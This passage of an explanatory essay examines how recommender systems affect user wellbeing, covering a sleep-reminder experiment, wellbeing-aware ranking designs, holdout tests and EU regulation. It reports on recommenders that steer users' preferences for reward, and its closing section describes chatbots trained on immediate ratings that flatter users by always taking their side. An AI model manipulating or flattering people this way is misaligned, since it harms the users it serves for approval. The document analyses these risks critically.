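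The theorem applies to harm that a feed causes indirectly by changing what people go looking for. The model leaves out harmful items in the feed itself, which a platform can move down directly, so some penalties may still be useful.

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) argue in *First, do no harm* that the penalty should grow with a user's vulnerability rather than stay fixed. They used a language model to rate films for psychological risk and therapeutic value. In their simulation, harmful films fell from 9.2 per cent of the top ten recommendations to none for a user in the most severe crisis, while a standard measure of ranking accuracy dropped from 0.220 to 0.150. But the researchers set the level of vulnerability themselves and the films did not affect it, so the simulation does not test whether the penalty still works when recommendations change the user.

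### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results of a campaign against late-night use run in spring 2022 by one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. When they used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to the ranking scores of the reminder videos until one appeared in their feed. Each person therefore received at most one boosted reminder, while a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with the same number from a control group. About 18.5 per cent of the campaign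 users and 2.3 per cent of the control users received a reminder.

| Outcome | Campaign group compared with control |
|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m., campaign week | +14.75% |
| All use, campaign week | +2.18% |
| All use, one to six weeks later | about +0.8% to +1.0% |
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m., eight weeks later | +3.6% |

These are averages over everyone in the campaign group, most of whom never received a reminder. If the campaign affected people only through the reminder, late-night use rose by about 93 per cent among those who received one because of the campaign. That is an unusually large effect for one short video, so the experiment needs replicating.

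The increase in late-night use is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis treats each user's eight days as independent, which makes the standard errors too small, but the increase would be about 13 standard errors from zero even if each user's eight days were identical. The campaign also had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app in those hours, or on live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to.

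Because the boost to reminders was randomised, we can conclude that it increased use and that the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. The study did not measure sleep or mood, so it cannot show whether anyone's wellbeing suffered. Extra viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. makes lost sleep likely, but some of these people may have been awake anyway.

Luo and colleagues propose that the campaign retrained the recommender. The system had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence of whether those users liked them. The reminders produced that evidence, and the system used it to build feeds that people found harder to leave. In support, they report that the mix of recommended videos changed during the campaign and stayed different for the next eight weeks. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most.

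Because the platform chose the groups at random, we know the campaign caused this change in the feed. But nobody varied the feed separately from the campaign's other effects, so the experiment cannot show that the new mix made people stay longer. Staying longer could instead have changed the mix, because the platform's scores take the time of day into account and people who stay up later may get more of whatever the system recommends at night.

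The details also fit the explanation imperfectly. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from about 3.92 to 4.07 per cent of recommendations, but celebrity videos rose only from 2.03 to 2.04 per cent. If the system had discovered unmet demand for celebrity videos, their share should have risen more. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

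The researchers considered whether the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. People watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities, which counts against this explanation. The researchers accept that the videos may have made people like the platform more in general. Habit could also have played a part alongside a retrained feed, since a week of staying up late can make the next late night easier. Retraining probably contributed, but the experiment does not show how much.

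### How far the concern applies to real feeds

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change people, but a feed can still change them. Luo and colleagues describe the ranking system in the sleep campaign as scoring videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares. If their explanation is right, ordinary retraining was enough to cause a lasting change in behaviour, without any planning. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the system that looked one step ahead also moved users well away from their starting preferences, though less than the planner did.

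Longer horizons can also protect users, if the harm eventually drives them away. Suppose hooked users have a 2 per cent chance of quitting the video app for good after each clip. The table gives the planner's total reward in the two-state example:

| Discount factor | Documentaries | Outrage clips, if nobody quits | Outrage clips, if hooked users may quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
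| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 27.0 |

When users may quit, only the planner with the middle horizon steers them. The shortest horizon ends before the gain from hooked users arrives, and the longest includes the loss when they leave. Facebook's year-long test suggests that real platforms sometimes face the situation in the last column, because treating users better by sending fewer notifications eventually increased use. The possibility of quitting does not protect people who are unhappy with a service but stay, as we would expect some to do because of temptation and habit.

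There is little evidence that deployed recommenders steer people because doing so increases reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform. The sleep campaign is evidence that a small change to a feed can have lasting effects, but not that the system was optimising for them. Many production systems also optimise over too short a horizon to gain reward from slow changes in their users.

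Kuaishou's retention system and Spotify's podcast recommendations optimise over longer periods, so it is more plausible that they change users. Their published gains do not establish whether they do, because a rise in return visits or listening days could mean that the system helped people find something they are glad to have found or that it made them more dependent on the app.

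## Ways to put wellbeing into the objective and check the result

A company that cares whether its users are better off, and not only whether they return, needs a measure of wellbeing. It can add this measure to the ranking score, require the ranking to keep it above a minimum, or use it to test each finished feed before launch.

### A term, a floor or a test

Suppose the video app can build three feeds. For each one it has predicted daily viewing and the change in WHO-5 wellbeing scores over three months, compared with today's feed:

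| Feed | Viewing per day | Predicted change in WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 60 min | −0.04 SD |
| Mixed | 56 min | −0.01 SD |
| Calm | 48 min | +0.01 SD |

The simplest design gives wellbeing a weight *w*:

score = minutes + w × predicted change in WHO-5

The weight *w* is the number of daily minutes of viewing the company will give up for 1 SD of wellbeing. The system chooses the thrillers at *w* = 100, the mixed feed at *w* = 200 and the calm feed at *w* = 500. Nobody knows the right weight, and a fixed weight doesn't guarantee any particular level of wellbeing. If better thrillers raise viewing to 72 minutes, a system with *w* = 200 switches to them, and predicted wellbeing drops from −0.01 to −0.04 SD.

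Published ranking weights can mislead outsiders. Measuring watch time in seconds instead of minutes cuts its weight to a sixtieth without changing the ranking, and a large weight on predictions that hardly differ between videos has little effect. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal before disclosing the relative weights.

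The second design fixes the amount of wellbeing and lets the price vary:

maximise average minutes, subject to average predicted change in WHO-5 ≥ floor

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the floor into a price that the system adjusts for itself. It maximises minutes + λ × (predicted change − floor), and after each round it updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (floor − predicted change))

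Suppose the wellbeing floor is zero, the step size is 10,000 and the weight on wellbeing starts at 200. The app first chooses the mixed feed, whose wellbeing effect is 0.01 SD below the floor, so each update raises the weight by 100. At 400, the mixed and calm feeds score equally. Giving each feed to half the users meets the floor exactly and yields an average of 52 minutes of viewing. No other combination of the three feeds that meets the floor gives more.

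When the thrillers improve to 72 minutes, the weight on wellbeing rises to 480 and the average wellbeing change stays at zero. But the best combination now gives thrillers to a fifth of users and the calm feed to everyone else. The users who get thrillers lose 0.04 SD each, which the average doesn't show because everyone else gains slightly.

Setting a minimum level of wellbeing for the worst-affected users would prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Singh and colleagues on a change to YouTube's recommender with a similar aim. The change was meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content viewed by the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it, rather than by the average user. It targeted exposure to a category of video, which a platform can count immediately, rather than how users felt.

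A weighted wellbeing term and a wellbeing floor both train the system on predicted wellbeing, so it will favour feeds whose benefits the surrogate index overestimates. A floor limits the damage somewhat because raising the prediction above the floor earns no extra reward, whereas a weighted term always rewards a higher prediction.

The third design keeps wellbeing out of the learner altogether. Staff survey people in an experiment and launch the feed only if:

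estimated effect − 1.96 × standard error > −m

Here *m* is the largest loss the company will accept. This rule is much stricter than launching whenever the test finds no significant harm, as the chances of passing show when *m* is 0.02 SD:

| Launch rule | Answers per group | A feed that costs 0.02 SD passes | A harmless feed passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant harm | 4,000 | 86% | 97.5% |
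| No significant harm | 39,200 | 20% | 97.5% |
| Rules out a loss of 0.02 SD | 4,000 | 2.5% | 14% |
| Rules out a loss of 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 2.5% | 80% |

A company benefits from running small surveys under the lenient rule, because they rarely detect harm. The strict rule blocks most harmless feeds when the survey is small, so the company has a reason to pay for a large one.

A launch test can reject a bad feed but doesn't help build a good one, and the feed keeps retraining after it passes. Few changes justify collecting tens of thousands of survey answers. A sensible company would probably combine the designs by setting a limit on an outcome it can predict reasonably well, such as regretted late-night use, and measuring sleep or WHO-5 scores directly in a separate launch test for its largest changes.

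### Signals other than engagement

The models that platforms train on surveys about single items predict users' answers poorly. The reported correlation between predicted and actual answers is 0.2, so choosing videos whose predicted answers are 1 standard deviation above average raises the actual answers by only 0.2 standard deviations. Ranking by these predictions can still change a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

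Survey results depend heavily on the question and the answer choices. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered choices from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose wording that gives convenient results. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

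Item surveys are common among the largest platforms, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, which covers a wider range of services, describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Pinterest uses survey answers to evaluate new models before launch, a small version of the third design.

Milli and colleagues tried ranking by what people say they want. In February 2023, they asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like the first ten in their engagement-based feed and the first ten in a chronological one. Users rated the engagement-based tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall, and the political ones 0.18 SD lower. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person had rated highest. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious, and it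 contained less partisan hostility.

However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so such a feed could reinforce an echo chamber. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided this, and people wanted the resulting feed just as much.

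The stated-preference feed used each person's actual answer about each tweet, information that no platform has. A real system would have to predict most of these answers, with a correlation of roughly 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The emotions were also immediate reactions to single tweets, so they are early signals at best.

Return visits need no survey. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the visits people make on impulse from those they make because the service is useful to them. They assume that an impulsive session draws someone back soon or not at all, while a worthwhile one keeps drawing them back for much longer:

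visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)]

Here *t* is the time since a past visit. That visit eventually triggers *a₁* further visits through impulse and *a₂* through lasting value, and *b₁* and *b₂* set how fast each influence fades, with *b₁* the larger. Suppose that *a₁* and *a₂* are both 0.5, *b₁* is 2 a day and *b₂* is 0.1 a day:

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day from impulse | Extra visits per day from lasting value |
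|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.92 | 0.050 |
| 1 day | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 7 days | almost 0 | 0.025 |

Each influence eventually produces half an extra visit, but after a week only the lasting one is still active. The method compares which sessions lead to early returns and which to late ones. It uses this to estimate two profiles for every user, one for impulse and one for value, and recommends items that suit the value profile. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two profiles under mild conditions, given enough data. In simulations, their recommender gave users much more value than one that maximised engagement.

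They have tested it only on synthetic data, which followed the assumption that impulses fade faster. They also say that the model leaves out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may no longer depend on how earlier ones went. This omission is serious here because the model would count a slow-fading habit as value, and the *Digital addiction* experiment suggested that habits can last for weeks. A platform could check for this error by asking users for whom the model estimates high value whether they want to use the app as much as they do.

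### What platforms found when they asked about wellbeing

Platforms have measured general wellbeing in experiments and mostly found no change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 people in which Facebook compared its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in wellbeing. If half of those people were in each group, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD, so the null result is fairly informative. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but wellbeing did not measurably change.

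One platform's summary was that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce the unwanted contact teenagers get from strangers, but raising teenagers' general wellbeing is hard. Even satisfaction with the product is hard to change. An internal Facebook document from 2020 describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. For example, experiments on individual users don't capture how publishers change what they produce in response to a ranking. The results still matter for design, because if overhauling the whole ranking barely changes general wellbeing, the predicted effects of single videos will be too similar to rank by. The ranking score should therefore use narrow measures of wellbeing, with broad measures used in the launch test.

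### Checking the surrogate against a holdout

With any of these designs, a company that relies on early signals has to find out whether its predictions come true. The workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long-run experiments. A practical procedure for the video app would be:

1. Fit the index on past experiments of the same kind. An index learned from notification tests can be badly wrong about ranking changes, and fitting one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as there are surrogates.
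2. Freeze the coefficients and write down the predicted effect of the new feed before any late outcomes arrive.
3. Launch the feed, but keep a random holdout on the old one, and keep retraining the models behind both.
4. Survey both groups at the start and again after 3, 6 and 12 months, and email people who have stopped using the app as well.
5. Compare the measured effect with the prediction, then refit the index with the new result included.

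Freezing matters because analysts who already know the answer can usually find an index that would have predicted it.

By the usual sample-size formula, the survey needs 39,200 answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD. If one person in ten responds, the app has to invite 392,000 people in each group:

| Effect to detect | Answers per group | Invitations per group |
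|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 392,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 1.6 million |

For a platform with 400 million users, 784,000 invitations reach 0.2 per cent of them. Adjusting for people's answers to the survey at the start can further reduce the number of answers needed. If their first and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36 per cent of the variance, and about 25,000 answers per group are enough. More invitations do not help if unhappy people ignore them all, so the app should also pay a random sample of non-responders to answer.

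A survey of this size tests the index as well as the feed. Suppose the frozen index predicts a gain of 0.022 SD and the survey measures a loss of 0.008 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.022 to +0.006. The interval includes zero, so the feed may be harmless, but it excludes the predicted gain, so the index was wrong. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence for the index than this error is against it, because errors in an index can cancel out. The company should therefore repeat the check with feeds that move the surrogates in different directions.

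A random sample may include too few members of a small group to detect small effects on them. Among 39,200 random respondents, about 392 belong to the heaviest-using 1 per cent, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on that group but not one much smaller. Detecting 0.05 SD would take 16 times as many of these users, so the holdout should oversample them.

### Year-long holdouts with public results

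Moehring and colleagues, in a proposal published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, want to make long holdouts compulsory. Each year, a platform would start a new holdout group and freeze that group's version of the service for at least 12 months. The group could still receive changes that reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, provided they do not increase engagement or revenue. The platform would have to publish three kinds of aggregate results: how many people in each group remained active after 1, 6 and 12 months, what they said about their experiences, and measures of broader harms and benefits such as wellbeing. It would have to include extra people from higher-risk groups, including minors and its heaviest users. An independent auditor would check the experiment each year.

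This would be a large change. Most platforms do not run any holdout for longer than a quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Publishing the results would give companies a reason to care about them, because everyone could see if a year of changes had raised use and lowered wellbeing.

But the comparison shows only whether the year's changes helped. If the feed was already harming people when the year began, it would keep harming both groups, and the difference between them may be zero. Platforms would also choose their own wellbeing measures. The proposal asks them to use measures validated by outside researchers where possible, but a company could still pick the one least likely to change. A regulator could prevent that by requiring a specific questionnaire.

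The most obvious objection is that long experiments require many users. A service with two million users would have to invite 39 per cent of them to detect an effect of 0.02 SD, and keeping that many people on an old version would slow down its other tests. This is a good reason to exempt small services or to let them look only for larger effects, since detecting 0.05 SD would require inviting about 6 per cent of users. It is a weak reason to exempt the largest platforms. Sigerson and colleagues' participants, most of whom work for such companies, thought that validating an index is often worth running a few long experiments.

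Treatments that change during an experiment make surrogates harder to test. A year-long holdout measures the combined effect of all the year's changes, so it is a fair check on the company's overall direction but a poor one on any particular surrogate. Testing a surrogate requires a separate holdout for one change. Even then, the ranking models keep learning from new data, and keeping each group's data apart may make the feed in the experiment differ from the one people get after launch.

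Answers about mood are also sensitive, and many people would not want a video app to have them. A weighted term or a floor needs a model that predicts how recommendations affect each user's wellbeing, and a company could use that model to find people at their most vulnerable. A launch test needs only two group averages, so an outside organisation could run the survey and share just those with the company. Moehring and colleagues point out that regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online without using platform data.

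The hardest objection is that optimizing for wellbeing is paternalistic. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching videos may know the downsides and think it worthwhile, and a company that overrides that choice is deciding how other people should live. Moehring and colleagues partly avoid the problem by not defining long-term value. Under their proposal, platforms would have to say how they measure it and offer users a choice of feeds.

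Letting people choose has a limited effect, though, because few change their settings. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. A company's choice of default will therefore decide what most people see, and choosing the feed with the most viewing is also a judgement about their interests. A reasonable compromise is to base the default on people's own assessments, such as whether they used the app more than they wanted to, and to let anyone switch back.

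### Where European regulation stands

EU regulators have acted on addictive design mainly through the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the act, partly because endless new content can put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's global turnover. In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

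Those cases concern features around the feed as much as the ranking. In November the Commission addressed the recommendations themselves, telling TikTok to change its "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission said the algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, which TikTok disputes.

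The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). This proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026).

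According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal would let people turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the law would still leave too much of the work to users. Meta's figures on hidden like counts support that objection. If the features stay on by default, most people will probably never turn them off.

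### The same error in chatbots

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers of AI chatbots are repeating the short-horizon mistake of early recommender systems. They point out that developers train chatbots largely on people's immediate judgements of answers, which reward whatever feels helpful or comforting at the time. A chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel may get high ratings and leave that person less willing to make up, and one that does all of a student's work may leave the student less able to do it. They warn against copying the recommender industry's remedy of optimising for "long-term value", because that has mostly meant retention. The paper reviews other studies and reports no new experiment, and the evidence for some of the harms it lists is still thin. They also acknowledge that slow effects are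 hard to attribute to particular chatbot behaviours, because much else happens in people's lives over the same months.
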